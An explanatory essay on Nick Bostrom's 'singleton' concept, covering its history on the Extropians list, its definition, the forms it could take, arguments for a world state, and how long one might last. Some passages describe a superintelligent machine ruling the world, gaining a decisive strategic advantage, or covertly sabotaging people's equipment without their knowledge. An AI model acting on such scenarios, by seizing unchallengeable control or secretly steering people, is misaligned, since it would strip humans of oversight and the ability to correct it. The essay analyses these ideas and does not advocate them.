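# Nick Bostrom's singleton and whether algorithmic decisions could replace human choice

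## Where the term comes from

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that no other can overrule. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this meaning in the late 1990s, and his note *What is a Singleton?* (2005) remains the usual reference. A world government or a machine too strong for anyone to challenge would be a singleton. An agency here is anything that produces coordinated, goal-directed behaviour, such as a person, a state, a machine, or even a moral code that everyone shares and enforces.

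Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and AI is one of the technologies he expects could help bring one about. A separate concern is that people, who already let algorithms make or shape many decisions, might keep doing so until they could no longer take those decisions back. An algorithm is a procedure precise enough for a machine to carry out step by step, such as long division or a program that ranks loan applicants. The word now also commonly covers systems that learn their procedure from data, without a programmer writing out the steps. Algorithms could displace human choice without a singleton forming, since the world might still have many rival powers. A singleton could also leave people in charge, as a democratic world republic would.

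### The word in mathematics and in programming

In set theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with collections, a singleton is a set with exactly one member. Braces mark a set, so {7} is the singleton whose only member is the number 7. The set and the number are different objects, since 7 is odd but {7} is neither odd nor even. The difference is clearer with the empty set, ∅, which has no members. The set {∅} has one member, ∅, so the two cannot be the same set.

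The one member of a singleton set can itself be a very large set. For example, the set whose only member is the set of all whole numbers is a singleton, because only direct members count. Bostrom's singletons are loosely similar in that they can contain billions of people with conflicting aims, as long as there is one agency at the top.

Software has a singleton of its own. In many programming languages the programmer writes a class, which is a template, and the running program makes objects from it, known as instances. A class for bank accounts might have a million instances. In 1995 Erich Gamma, Richard Helm, Ralph Johnson and John Vlissides published *Design Patterns*, a catalogue of reusable solutions to common problems in program design. Their Singleton pattern is a class that permits one instance and gives the whole program access to it. One of their examples was the printer spooler,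 the component that queues documents for printing. In simplified code:

```
class Spooler:
    private static instance = none
    private constructor Spooler()

    static function get():
        if instance is none:
            instance = new Spooler()
        return instance
```

The first call to `get()` finds no spooler and makes one. Every later call, from anywhere in the program, returns that same object. Because the constructor is private, no other part of the program can make a second. The trouble appears in the code that uses it:

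```
function print_invoice(invoice):
    page = lay_out(invoice)
    Spooler.get().add(page)
```

`print_invoice` needs both an invoice and the spooler, but its first line mentions only the invoice, so a programmer has to read the body to learn about the spooler. A test can't easily give the function a dummy spooler, so it may print on a real printer. If some distant part of the program changes the spooler's settings, `print_invoice` behaves differently even though nobody has edited it.

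The software writer Kevlin Henney (2008) based his case against the pattern in *The PfA Papers* mainly on this hidden dependence. He argued that most singletons in real programs are just global variables (values that any part of a program can reach), and that programs very rarely need to forbid a second instance. His remedy is to make the object once, at the highest level that needs it, and pass it down explicitly, so that the first line becomes `print_invoice(invoice, spooler)`. This leaves the number of spoolers up to the application, where he thinks that decision belongs. Henney also saw a warning in the fact that many etymologies derive "singleton" from "single" on the model of "simpleton".

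Bostrom's term shares little with these two beyond the idea of "only one", and the evidence suggests that it was not derived from either. His note opens by distinguishing his meaning from the set-theoretic one but doesn't mention programming. Neither do his mailing-list messages of 1998 or his papers of 2002 and 2004. *Singleton*, a later reference entry on LessWrong, a discussion site much concerned with AI, cites only Bostrom's own texts. He may have come across the programming pattern, since *Design Patterns* had been in print for three years by 1998 and he was discussing his idea with people who knew software well. But this is only a coincidence of dates, and the resemblance is slight. A program can hold dozens of singletons, each from a different class, and each is unique only because a programmer wrote the restriction, whereas Bostrom's singleton keeps itself unique by preventing rivals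 from arising.

### Bostrom's wording, 1998 to 2006

Some of the ideas are a little older than the term. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), an essay on what philosophers could contribute to forecasting, Bostrom discussed superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He put the chance that someone would create one within 40 years at more than 50 percent. He also offered a speculative explanation for why no alien civilisation had visibly colonised space. If there were a sound reason against colonising, every superintelligence might discover it and impose the same policy on its own civilisation, either by seizing power or by explaining the reason so clearly that any government would agree. Bostrom called this the strong convergence hypothesis. The essay does not use the word "singleton", but the 2005 note lists a convergence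 of values among advanced cultures as one way a singleton could form.

By September 1998 Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, was using the term and had defined it. On the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had attributed to him a prediction of a "noncompetitive ecology". Bostrom (1998) replied in *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, repeating his definition of a singleton as "a power which does not face any external competition" and is limited only by physical nature and its own standards. Such a power could still choose to maintain the most savage competition within itself. He added a "singleton thesis", that a permanent singleton would form in the "non-distant future", and gave the address of a long and very unfinished paper on it. His later version of the thesis is more cautious. It replaces the near date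 with "eventually" and does not require the singleton to be permanent.

Taken literally, the September definition is too broad. A world government with no outside rivals would qualify even if it were too weak to direct anything and could not collect taxes or stop its provinces from going to war with one another.

Two months later the definition came up again in a thread titled "Singleton and programming". Yudkowsky had started the thread to discuss how a future superintelligent mind would organise its own code, and he did not mention the software design pattern also called a singleton. Yudkowsky (1998), in *SI: Singleton and programming*, guessed that a mind built for maximum efficiency would not duplicate its calculations, and asked whether the human race needed five billion copies of the algorithm for walking. Anders Sandberg, another member of the list, had objected that a mind with one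 copy of each algorithm would be in trouble whenever that copy failed or was in the outer solar system. Yudkowsky thought that about five copies would be enough protection. He came closest to Bostrom's topic in one line, where he suggested that ideal efficiency requires just one entity in all the universes after the singularity, the point at which superhuman intelligence takes over technical progress.

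On 22 November, Bostrom (1998) joined the thread with *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, writing that he was "still looking for a really good definition" and hoped to finish the paper over Christmas. The concept he described had more to do with efficiency on a global scale than with unity of mind. A singleton could have one mind or contain a great many independent ones, including human minds, but it would prevent a wasteful race to colonise space of the kind that the economist Robin Hanson had modelled. It might adopt any of a large number of goals, and one of Bostrom's examples was to let everyone pursue their own goals free of coercion.

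The remark about efficiency adds what the September definition lacked, and it points towards the coordination problem, on which Bostrom later built his account. In a coordination problem, each party acts sensibly alone, but all of them like the outcome less than one they could reach together. Suppose a million people would each gladly pay 100 dollars to save a forest, and the full 100 million dollars would save it. One person's share is only a millionth of the total and will almost certainly not decide whether the forest survives, so each person sensibly keeps the money and the forest is lost. Everyone would have preferred to pay if they could have been sure that the others would too. An agency that can collect from all of them solves the problem, but a power that merely lacks external rivals might not be able to.

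Peter McCluskey, also on the list, suggested that Bostrom had described a "noncoercive world government", and that the phrase sounded odd because nobody could satisfy all the desires it combined. A week after his first contribution to the thread, Bostrom (1998), in a second *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, answered that freedom from coercion does not mean getting everything one wants. His example was mind uploading, a hypothetical technology that would scan a brain in enough detail to reproduce its neurons and their connections on a computer, where the person's memories, character and (on Bostrom's view) consciousness would continue. A singleton that controlled the computers could make it physically impossible for uploads to injure or rob one another, or to prevent others by force from forming their own communities. Nobody would receive orders, and people would choose freely among the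 actions open to them, but the singleton would limit which actions those were. Whether that leaves human choice intact depends a good deal on who set the limits and whether anyone can still change them, and Bostrom's reply did not address either point.

The term was in print by 2002. In *Existential Risks*, published that year, Bostrom surveyed the ways humanity might die out or permanently lose most of its potential, and an appendix set out one slow route in eleven steps. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve quickly, and those that spent resources on anything unproductive would lose ground to those that only worked. A society could use taxes to protect the less productive ones, but it would then fall behind societies that did not. The remedy might therefore work only if there were "only one independent agent" at the highest level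 of organisation, and Bostrom proposed to call such an organisation a singleton. He left open whether one would ever form.

A fuller version of the same argument, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), had circulated as a draft since May 2001. It defines a singleton as a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level, which may or may not be a world government. Bostrom's online text of the chapter cites works as late as 2009, so this exact wording may be later than the printed one. His next text on the subject, a note devoted to the term, is dated 2005 but appeared in 2006 in the journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations*, so some writers cite it as 2005 and others as 2006. In a footnote Bostrom described it as a write-up of informal remarks he had published in 2002. He gave no title, but the appendix to *Existential Risks* fits the description.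 The note adds two points missing from the message of September 1998, that the agency at the top can deal with both internal and external threats and that it has effective control over the major features of its domain. Bostrom returned to the concept in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The entry on the term at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, cites pages 104 to 107 of the book.

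Bostrom used "singleton" for a power in 1998, for an organisation in 2002, and from the 2004 chapter onwards for a world order in which one power is supreme. He does not always keep the power and the order distinct. The 2005 note defines a singleton as a world order, but a few lines later it gives a friendly superintelligent machine as an example. The context usually makes clear which he means. The distinction still matters for the position of human beings, because they would be part of the supreme agency in a democratic world republic, but under a ruling machine they would only live in the order it controls.

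## What counts as a singleton

In his 2005 note, Bostrom defined a singleton as having "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that would hold two powers. He added a property that he thinks all singletons share. Under this definition, a government of the whole Earth might not be a singleton, and a singleton might exist without any government.

### The wording of the definition

A world order is a distribution of power, and the "world" is everything within reach. Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. Two civilisations in galaxies too distant ever to exchange signals might each have one. But anybody who can reach Earth belongs to the same world as its inhabitants, even if they live on another planet.

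"Single" refers to the number of agencies at the top, and one agency may contain many people and institutions. A parliament, for example, has hundreds of members who disagree, but it passes one law. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom wrote that a singleton has to be a monolith only in the trivial sense that it has some procedure for solving its internal coordination problems. He therefore counted a stable alliance of leading powers as a possible singleton. Suppose three great powers agree to settle every dispute by majority vote. If each can leave after losing, the vote is little more than advice and there are still three agencies at the top. If none can leave, perhaps because they have merged their armies, there is only one. Bostrom speculated that advanced beings might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance, using technologies that scan minds and control motivation.

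The EA Forum entry expresses Bostrom's broad sense of "agency" as a requirement that humanity behave "roughly like a coherent agent". Gravity does not qualify because it has no goals, even though it applies everywhere and nobody can disobey it. A government clearly qualifies if it considers whether to dam a river or move the villages below it, and then carries out its choice. A population without a government might also qualify if its members reliably acted together towards the same goals.

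The phrase "at the highest level" allows any number of agencies lower down. A town council decides where to build a road, but a national government may be able to overrule it. Nobody can overrule the strongest national governments, so today's world is multipolar, with several independent powers at the top. In a singleton, provinces could still make most decisions, but one agency could reverse any that mattered to it.

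### Two powers and a shared property

The agency's first power is to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy. Bostrom presumably means that it can reliably defeat its challengers, since he counts a democratic world republic as a possible singleton and no human government can prevent every plot or mutiny. The power doesn't have to be permanent, because he writes only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" once it had formed. A world republic could even let its citizens vote to dissolve it, as the voters would be part of the supreme agency and so not a threat to it.

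The second power is effective control over the major features of the agency's domain. Bostrom's examples are taxation and the allocation of territory. Either power could exist without the other. A world government might collect taxes and draw borders everywhere even though its own generals could depose it at any time. An indestructible fortress that killed all attackers and did nothing else would be secure, but it would control very little.

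Both powers are abilities, so a singleton need not use them. An agency that levies no taxes still has power over taxation if it could start levying them tomorrow. Bostrom relies on this when he says that a singleton could be a rather minimal structure and could permit novelty and experiment. It could wait, because it would still be able to intervene if some development threatened its constitution.

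According to Bostrom, all singletons have the ability to solve global coordination problems. For most of his examples, this follows from the two powers. An agency that controls taxation can collect everyone's 100 dollars for the threatened forest, and if it has no rivals, nobody can avoid paying by moving to a country that charges nothing. A singleton may choose not to use this ability. For example, a dictator who could end an arms race between two provinces might let it continue to keep them occupied with each other. Bostrom later called this ability the defining characteristic of a singleton and said that it must cover all the major global coordination problems.

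### The forms a singleton could take

Bostrom's most familiar examples of a singleton are a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. The two could have identical powers and differ only in who directs them. In the republic, the inhabitants or their elected representatives would choose the singleton's goals.

A superintelligent machine would be a singleton if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. An uploaded human mind that had enhanced itself to the same degree and taken over the world would also be one. According to the LessWrong entry, a singleton need not support a civilisation and might destroy the existing one on coming to power, so a machine alone on Earth would still count.

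At the other extreme, Bostrom describes a machine that would be almost undetectable in daily life. It would only maintain certain background conditions, such as security. For example, people who tried to build a doomsday weapon might find that their equipment kept failing, and might blame bad luck. The machine might also deliberately increase the diversity of the society it protected, if that served its goals. Bostrom's point is that a singleton need not be rigid or micromanage like a large bureaucracy. In *Is God a Subtle Singleton?*, the blogger Lincoln Cannon (2009) combined the passage with Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, and noticed a similarity to some theistic views. The comparison shows that the definition, unusually, doesn't require anyone to recognise, accept or even know about the supreme agency, whereas a government could hardly function if nobody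 did.

The two remaining forms have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values. The agency would consist of those values together with everyone who held them.

In the other, a single moral code spreads until everyone follows it. The code tells its followers to treat one another better than outsiders, and Bostrom argues that once enough people adopt it, the rest may find it in their own interest to join. He gives no figures, but suppose each person has 100 trading partners, and following the code costs 300 dollars a year in profitable but forbidden deals. Every partner who follows the code gives fellow followers discounts worth 10 dollars a year. Someone with 20 followers among their partners would gain 200 dollars by joining and lose 300, so a selfish person stays out. With 40 followers, the gain is 400 dollars and joining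 pays. Each new member makes joining more attractive for the next, so the code can spread to people who care nothing for its morality.

The turning point here is 30 followers. With fewer, the code depends on people who believe in it enough to bear a loss, and it would shrink if they stopped believing. This is why Bostrom requires enough followers before self-interest can lead others to join.

He also requires that monitoring and enforcement be feasible, because a selfish person does best by collecting the discounts while secretly making the forbidden deals. Let *n* be the number of followers among someone's partners, *b* the yearly benefit from each, *c* the yearly cost of obeying, and *q* the share of followers who see through a pretender and refuse the discount. An honest follower gains *nb* − *c*, and a pretender gains (1 − *q*)*nb*, so honesty is better only when *qnb* is greater than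 *c*. If all 100 partners follow the code, more than 30 percent of them must be able to detect a pretender. If only 50 follow it, the threshold rises to 60 percent, so a young code needs much better detection than an established one.

Followers of the code also need a reason to withhold the discounts from outsiders, since trading with them might otherwise be good business. The code can provide one by treating anyone who favours outsiders as an outsider too. Even a universal code would not automatically be a singleton, since it might require only good manners. Bostrom adds that the code must be prescriptive enough to produce effectively coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. A code that required everyone to help stop an arms race and specified how to share the work would come much closer.

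### How a singleton differs from similar things

The nearest familiar idea is world government, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes as all humankind "united under one common political authority". Bostrom treats this as one of many types of singleton. The moral code he gives as an example has no political authority, and a superintelligent machine might rule a world that contained no human beings. Some world governments would not be singletons, because their member states could ignore their laws.

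A hegemon is a state that dominates others without ruling them. It can offer them money or threaten them with sanctions, but those states keep their own armies and can refuse if they are willing to accept the consequences. In a singleton, nobody could successfully refuse the supreme agency on a matter it was determined to control.

A monopoly is narrower still. It is the only seller of some product, and it usually relies on a state that protects its property and could break it up. Selling all the world's electricity would not by itself make a company a singleton, though the company could become one if it grew so powerful that no government dared to act against it.

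A singleton is defined by how power is distributed and a superintelligence by how capable a mind is, though Bostrom's example of the machine makes the two easy to confuse. A world republic of people with ordinary human intelligence could be a singleton. Ten superintelligent machines of similar strength would not be one if their goals conflicted, because they would be rivals.

Bostrom says that a singleton need not resemble a hive mind, in which many individuals think as one. It could contain many forms of life with their own goals. A hive mind on Mars would also not be a singleton if it faced an equally powerful one on Earth.

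### Hard cases

The United Nations is not a singleton, although Bostrom names it, with the League of Nations, as one of the two most ambitious attempts so far at a limited form of world government. According to *The controversial case for a world government*, an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas, the UN's charter contains key elements of a proposal by the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Kant believed that reason demanded a world republic, but he settled for a voluntary association of free states that would promote peace without coercive powers. The UN's Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise the use of force, but any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision. The UN also depends on its members for money and troops, so it cannot hold supremacy over the strongest states. At present, each permanent member can act independently. If the five always acted together and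 none could leave, they would come closer to being a singleton, since they might then form a stable alliance of the kind Bostrom describes.

A dominant state that faces nuclear-armed rivals is not a singleton either, however large its economy and however many allies it has. A much weaker country with a few dozen missiles that would survive an attack can threaten the dominant state's existence, and a singleton must be able to prevent such threats. The dominant state also can't tax its rivals or redraw their borders. It would count as a singleton if it could disarm them all without suffering unacceptable losses, a lead that Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Until then, even rivals that usually did as it wished could choose to stop.

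Bostrom says that a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach, because there would be more than one agency at the top. The colonies could arm themselves or compete with Earth for the resources of other planets, and Earth's government might be unable to stop them. Much depends on what counts as independent. A Moon base that would run out of air without monthly deliveries from Earth is hardly a rival, even if it has its own government.

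Distance is another difficulty, since a government can't police colonists whose replies take thousands of years to arrive. In a footnote to the 2004 chapter, Bostrom suggests that a singleton could give all the colonists it sent out a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. One of those laws would require them to pass the desire on to their descendants, with checks that improved as technology did. The probability of defection would then approach zero.

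For a line of colonisers to keep the shared goal indefinitely, the risk of losing it must fall fast enough, not just approach zero. If each generation has a 1 percent chance of losing the goal, the chance that none has lost it after 100 generations is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves with every generation, the total risk is no more than 2 percent, however long the line continues. But if it falls only from 1 in 100 to 1 in 101, then to 1 in 102 and so on, it still approaches zero, yet a defection becomes practically certain in the long run. By the time the risk has dropped to 1 in 9,900, the chance that every generation has stayed loyal is only 1 percent. If the checks improved fast enough, the colonies and Earth could reasonably count as one singleton, held together by a shared goal that each colony enforced on its own descendants,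 although Earth could no longer give orders.

A treaty body that enforces a single rule is harder to classify. One example would be an agency with inspectors and troops, created by all countries to enforce a ban on nuclear weapons. If the agency had to borrow its troops from national armies, a great power that cheated could probably defy it, so it would not be a singleton. If it could defeat any army by itself, it could also demand taxes or impose borders, whatever its mandate said. Bostrom later argued that an agency able to enforce treaties on the vital security interests of rival states would in effect have to be a singleton. This seems right for an organisation with soldiers, because its leaders could always choose to exceed its mandate.

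A machine that could disable every nuclear warhead on Earth but do nothing else would not be a singleton. No country could defy it on warheads, but countries could still fight conventional wars and race one another to colonise space, so the machine would not control the major features of its domain. The almost undetectable enforcer may do just as little from day to day, but it counts as a singleton because it could do far more.

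The last case is a world in which everyone shares the same values but nobody enforces them. If people cared about strangers as much as about themselves, conflicts of interest would disappear, but some coordination problems would remain. The forest example would still pose one if anything less than the full sum achieved nothing. If everyone expects the others to pay, each person has a good reason to pay too. If everyone expects that nobody else will pay, even an unselfish person would keep the money, because a payment would be wasted. Both outcomes can persist, but a public announcement would probably be enough to move everyone from the bad one to the good one, because nobody would want to break a promise to pay. Talking is therefore often enough for people with the same values to solve problems that would otherwise require taxes.

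Such people would still be vulnerable to anyone who stopped sharing their values. Bostrom argues that values can drift as individuals learn and change, and that even a small minority devoted entirely to multiplying could eventually outgrow everyone else. If the majority does nothing, it loses its supremacy, and the world was never a singleton. If its values lead it to act together against the minority, it has enforcement, even without a police force. Either way, the case as described fails. The 2005 note's example of converging values may escape this problem, because every sufficiently advanced mind in it arrives at the same values, so a rival strong enough to be dangerous would already agree with everyone else.

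### Whether the concept is too broad

One objection to including forms without a ruler is that Bostrom's concept becomes too broad to be useful. If people who happen to agree can be an "agency", the same word covers a world dictatorship and a world in which nobody gives orders. Life under the two would have almost nothing in common, and we would learn little about how one might collapse from studying the other. A broad definition also makes the prediction that a singleton will form easier to fulfil, because more outcomes count. At worst, someone could look back at any peaceful period and claim that it had been a singleton based on shared values.

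Bostrom accepts that the concept is much broader and more abstract than that of a world government, but he argues that intelligent species able to solve global coordination problems may, in the long run, develop very differently from species that are not. If so, it is useful to have one term for everything that provides this ability. Electricians similarly call glass, rubber and dry air insulators, although they are very different materials, because for some purposes all that matters is that none of them readily conducts a current.

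This is a good reply as long as everything on the list has the ability. Bostrom ensures that a moral code has it by requiring enough followers, workable enforcement and rules that produce coordinated action. He sets no such conditions for converging values and says only that the result would be a singleton. The same conditions should apply there, because people who agree about goals may still be unable to act on them together or deal with those who later change their minds. Most worlds where people merely agree would then not count as singletons, and nobody could call a peaceful period a singleton without showing that something would have stopped a challenger.

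The corrected concept also excludes some worlds that look like singletons because they never change. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom noted that a world government might not be the only stable arrangement that could permanently halt progress, and that many regions have great difficulty building institutions that support growth. A whole planet could stagnate this way under hundreds of weak governments, none of which wanted the stagnation or could end it. A world dictator who banned new technology might produce the same poverty, but could also lift the ban. The distinction is useful because only the second world has an agency able to change course.

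Bostrom's reply justifies the concept mainly for questions about coordination, such as whether anyone could prevent an arms race. It is much less helpful for questions about freedom or who holds power, which depend mostly on the differences between a republic, a dictatorship and a hidden machine. The concept's breadth also limits what a piece of evidence can show. For example, signs that states are merging into larger units would make a world government more likely, but would not show whether advanced cultures tend to converge on the same values.

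## The hypothesis that a singleton will form

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. In his 2005 note, Bostrom called this an open question, though he thought the hypothesis was "more likely true than not". He gave no date or exact probability.

The word "eventually" makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. A singleton could form ten thousand years from now and collapse after a decade, and the hypothesis would still be true. If every century brings the same 2 percent chance that a singleton forms and 1 percent chance that intelligent life dies out first, the probability that a singleton comes before extinction is 2/(2 + 1), or about 67 percent. As long as the chances stay constant, a singleton is more likely than not whenever its chance per century exceeds that of extinction, even if both are tiny. But the chances could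 change. Anyone who rejects the hypothesis must expect either extinction or a world in which singletons are, or become, practically impossible.

### The growth of political units

Bostrom's main historical argument is that people have organised themselves on ever larger scales. They once lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they have since added regional alliances and international organisations. He cites Robert Wright's book *Nonzero* (1999) for this trend, and thinks extrapolating it leads to a singleton.

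The number of independent political units has fallen. *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro, estimated that there were about half a million around 1500 BC, most of them single villages, and put the present number at 193. *Why a World State is Inevitable*, by the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003), cited an older estimate by Carneiro of 600,000 in 1000 BC. Wendt's later talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015), gave the same figure for 5,000 years ago.

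These differences affect any extrapolation. On Carneiro's figures, the number has halved about every 310 years, and at that pace 193 states would become one in about 2,300 years. Wendt's two datings give about 2,000 and 3,300 years. The curve has to level off somewhere, because it would otherwise predict half a state three or four centuries later. The figures alone can't show whether it would level off at one state or at twelve.

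Carneiro thought that political units merged because of war in confined spaces. He noticed that the Kuikuru of central Brazil, who lived in a village of about 145 people, got more food from each unit of land than the Inca, who had an empire of some ten million, so productive farming was not enough to create a state. In Amazonia, defeated villagers could clear another piece of forest and start again. In the valleys of coastal Peru, with desert on either side, they had nowhere to go and had to submit. Villages became chiefdoms in this way, and chiefdoms that conquered their neighbours became states. Carneiro believed that this trend would ultimately unify the world politically. As in those valleys, the defeated now have hardly any unclaimed land to flee to anywhere on Earth.

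Carneiro's theory is controversial. *Early State Formation* rejects it completely, objecting that the mountains around the Basin of Mexico, one of his main examples, were no obstacle to people who walked everywhere. But if Carneiro is right about conquest, the trend may have lost its main cause. As Wendt pointed out, conquering other states was normal two centuries ago and is now considered completely illegitimate. Trying to conquer a nuclear power would also be suicidal.

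The last merger faces a further problem. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* (2009) reviews the theory that large hierarchies arise in response to warfare between groups. If the theory is right, the pressure to unite should weaken as rivals disappear. Two blocs might each hold together out of fear of the other, with neither able to absorb its rival. Wendt finds it implausible that consolidation would stop at two states that balance each other forever. He may be right, but the balance could end with the blocs breaking up instead of merging. According to *Comparing World-Systems*, the territories of political units have grown over the long run, but with cycles of growth and decline.

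The colonial empires broke up after 1945, and the number of states rose. Wendt counts this in favour of his theory because he thinks that peoples will only join a larger union willingly once others have recognised them as equals. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which left the Soviet Union in 1991 and joined the European Union in 2004, are among the cases that fit well. But if mergers and break-ups both support the theory, counting states can't test it. A better test is whether independent states hand over control of their armies, and Wendt acknowledges that the European Union's members have given up less control there than in other areas.

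The same difficulty affects the highest level of political organization in Bostrom's argument. A nation state can overrule its provinces, but an alliance usually can't overrule its strongest member, so alliances and international bodies may differ in kind from a larger state. Bostrom warned in *The Future of Human Evolution* that past progress doesn't guarantee more of it, and that caution applies to political integration too. The historical record is good evidence that people can cooperate on scales that would once have seemed impossible, but much weaker evidence that they will end up with one supreme agency.

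### Technology for and against central control

The political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought technology had already removed one obstacle to ruling the world. In the 1967 edition of *Politics Among Nations*, he argued that the great ancient empires failed to conquer the whole world and keep it because they lacked the technical means, which modern weapons, transport and communications now provided. A modern emperor could hear of a revolt within minutes and fly in troops the next day, whereas an ancient one might have learned of it months after it began.

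Morgenthau was writing about what is technically possible, not what is likely. His would-be conqueror has to defeat rivals with the same technology, some of whom have nuclear weapons. Decolonisation also counts against the idea that good technology is enough to hold an empire together. The European empires had radio, aircraft and machine guns but still lost most of their colonies within a few decades of 1945.

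Bostrom's list of helpful technologies goes further than Morgenthau's and includes better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI. A government that could reliably test the loyalty of every officer might discover a plotter before they recruited anyone else. Bostrom also thinks a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could let one agency stop all others from catching up.

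He grants that cryptography could have the opposite effect, especially as more of life and the economy moves online. Each bit added to an encryption key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, so a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all. One person with a cheap computer can therefore lock a message that a whole state can't open by trying keys. A government that can't read messages or trace payments will find it harder to discover plots and collect taxes, both of which a singleton needs to be able to do.

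However, a hidden camera can record a message before the sender encrypts it, and nobody can encrypt physical assets such as farms and power stations. Bostrom claims only that cryptography may hinder singletons that rely on strong central control. Cryptography seems more likely to change how a government keeps control than to make control impossible, but this depends on which technologies improve fastest.

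### Catastrophes and the demand for coordination

Bostrom next argues that people might come to want a singleton. If solving some global problems requires one, support could grow as those problems become more obvious, and a war fought with weapons of mass destruction could speed this up. He cites the League of Nations and the United Nations as historical examples, since they grew directly out of the two world wars.

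Both cases show that catastrophes can create demand for common institutions, but in neither did the great powers give up their independence. The League had no armed force of its own and relied on powers that were reluctant to act. Conditions were unusually good for a stronger institution after 1945. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, atomic scientists lobbied for international control of atomic energy, and in 1946 Albert Einstein called for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons. The United World Federalists, founded in 1947, wanted to turn the UN into a federation with power over armaments. Soviet leaders saw the Western proposals as attempts to impose American capitalism on the world, and the plans failed.

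The war increased the demand for a common authority, but it also left two powerful victors who didn't trust each other to run one. A future war could easily do the same. It might also destroy the trade, communications and trust that a world government would need. Bostrom allows that people may resist a singleton if they think its drawbacks and risks outweigh its benefits. Two cases are too few to tell whether people would support or resist a singleton after a catastrophe, but they suggest that even a very large catastrophe may not be enough to produce one.

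### Wendt's argument for inevitability

Wendt makes a much stronger claim than Bostrom. He argues that a world state is inevitable, and guesses that it will take 100 to 200 years. He defines a world state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence across the world. The concept overlaps with that of a singleton, but neither guarantees the other. A dictator who ruled the world by fear alone could head a singleton but would lack legitimacy. Wendt's world state could leave taxation and even armies to its members, so it might not have all the powers Bostrom requires.

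The first of the two forces driving the process is military competition. States with no authority above them can't be sure of one another's intentions, so they arm, and over time their weapons become more destructive. Wendt took much of this argument from the political theorist Daniel Deudney, but thinks it is not enough, because nuclear powers can deter one another and may prefer a stand-off to giving up their independence.

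The second force is the desire for recognition, an idea from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. People and groups want others to accept that they have rights, and they often fight when others refuse. A master can force a slave to show respect, but this means little to the master because he does not respect the slave. Wendt concludes that only mutual recognition between equals is stable in the long run. He describes five stages on the way there, though the world might skip some or temporarily slip back.

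| Stage | Relations between states | Why Wendt expects change |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Each may conquer the others | Equals exhaust each other, and conquered peoples revolt |
| Society of states | They accept one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars | The wars become too costly, and citizens don't want to die in them |
| World society | They settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help the victim of an aggressor |
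| Collective security | They all defend any member under attack | A member can leave, rearm and attack |
| World state | A common authority enforces the rules | No internal cause of collapse remains |

The last step is the hardest to believe, because the most powerful states have the most to lose. Wendt replies that destructive weapons will spread to smaller states and groups, until the great powers are safer under enforceable law than outside it. But the great powers might instead try harder to stop the spread. Wendt also argues that recognition isn't genuine until someone can enforce it. Yet Norway and Sweden have been at peace for more than a century without a common authority to compel them, and neither seems to feel unrecognised. The fourth stage might therefore last indefinitely.

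Wendt also uses "inevitable" in a special sense. He compares the world to an embryo, which will become an adult unless disease or death intervenes, and he accepts that an asteroid, a plague or an ecological collapse could prevent a world state. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected that very little except death is beyond the power of human free will, and that Wendt neglects human agency while relying on it. E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* objects instead that institutions depend on the route by which people reached them. If early choices make later alternatives too difficult to adopt, different routes could lead to different permanent results.

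By 2015 Wendt thought that his explanation also needed a moral argument. Democracy requires those in power to answer to the people they affect, and he argued that this should include foreigners. His argument makes the last step more plausible but less inevitable, since people might not be persuaded. Deudney, who had claimed only that integration was probable, has since rejected a hierarchical world state as impractical and proposes a federal system of mutual restraint instead. Bostrom's hypothesis could still be true if Deudney is right, because a sufficiently binding federation might itself be a singleton.

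### Whether a singleton would last

Bostrom thinks a singleton could last forever because it would have no external rivals and might be able to prevent internal ones through surveillance, mind control and other security technologies. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, he adds that it would have to keep any group of inhabitants from outgrowing the rest and overturning its constitution, for example by taxing some kinds of agents more heavily and banning the most dangerous ones.

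A singleton with a constant risk of collapse would need to keep that risk to about 1 in 1.4 million per year to have even a 50 percent chance of lasting a million years. The philosopher John Rawls, following Kant, expected a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil wars. Wendt thinks a despotic world government would be fragile too, because the subjects it refused to recognise would eventually try to break away.

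Wendt concedes, however, that very unequal societies have survived for long periods, sometimes because people believed they deserved nothing better and sometimes because they couldn't organise a revolt. Bostrom's technologies would strengthen both causes, since mind control could remove the wish to rebel and surveillance could remove the opportunity. The remaining danger would be the technology's operators, who could use it to take power themselves unless it controlled them too. Wendt raises a similar problem for any state that rests on force alone, because its soldiers and police are armed and nothing protects them from one another. Bostrom's claim is plausible for a singleton that had solved the problem of controlling its operators, but no government has come close to doing so.

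### The problem of distance

Space makes it harder to form and keep a singleton. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so an order could take tens of thousands of years to reach a distant colony. Bostrom treats this as a technical problem, to be solved by sending out colonists who will always want to obey the singleton's basic laws.

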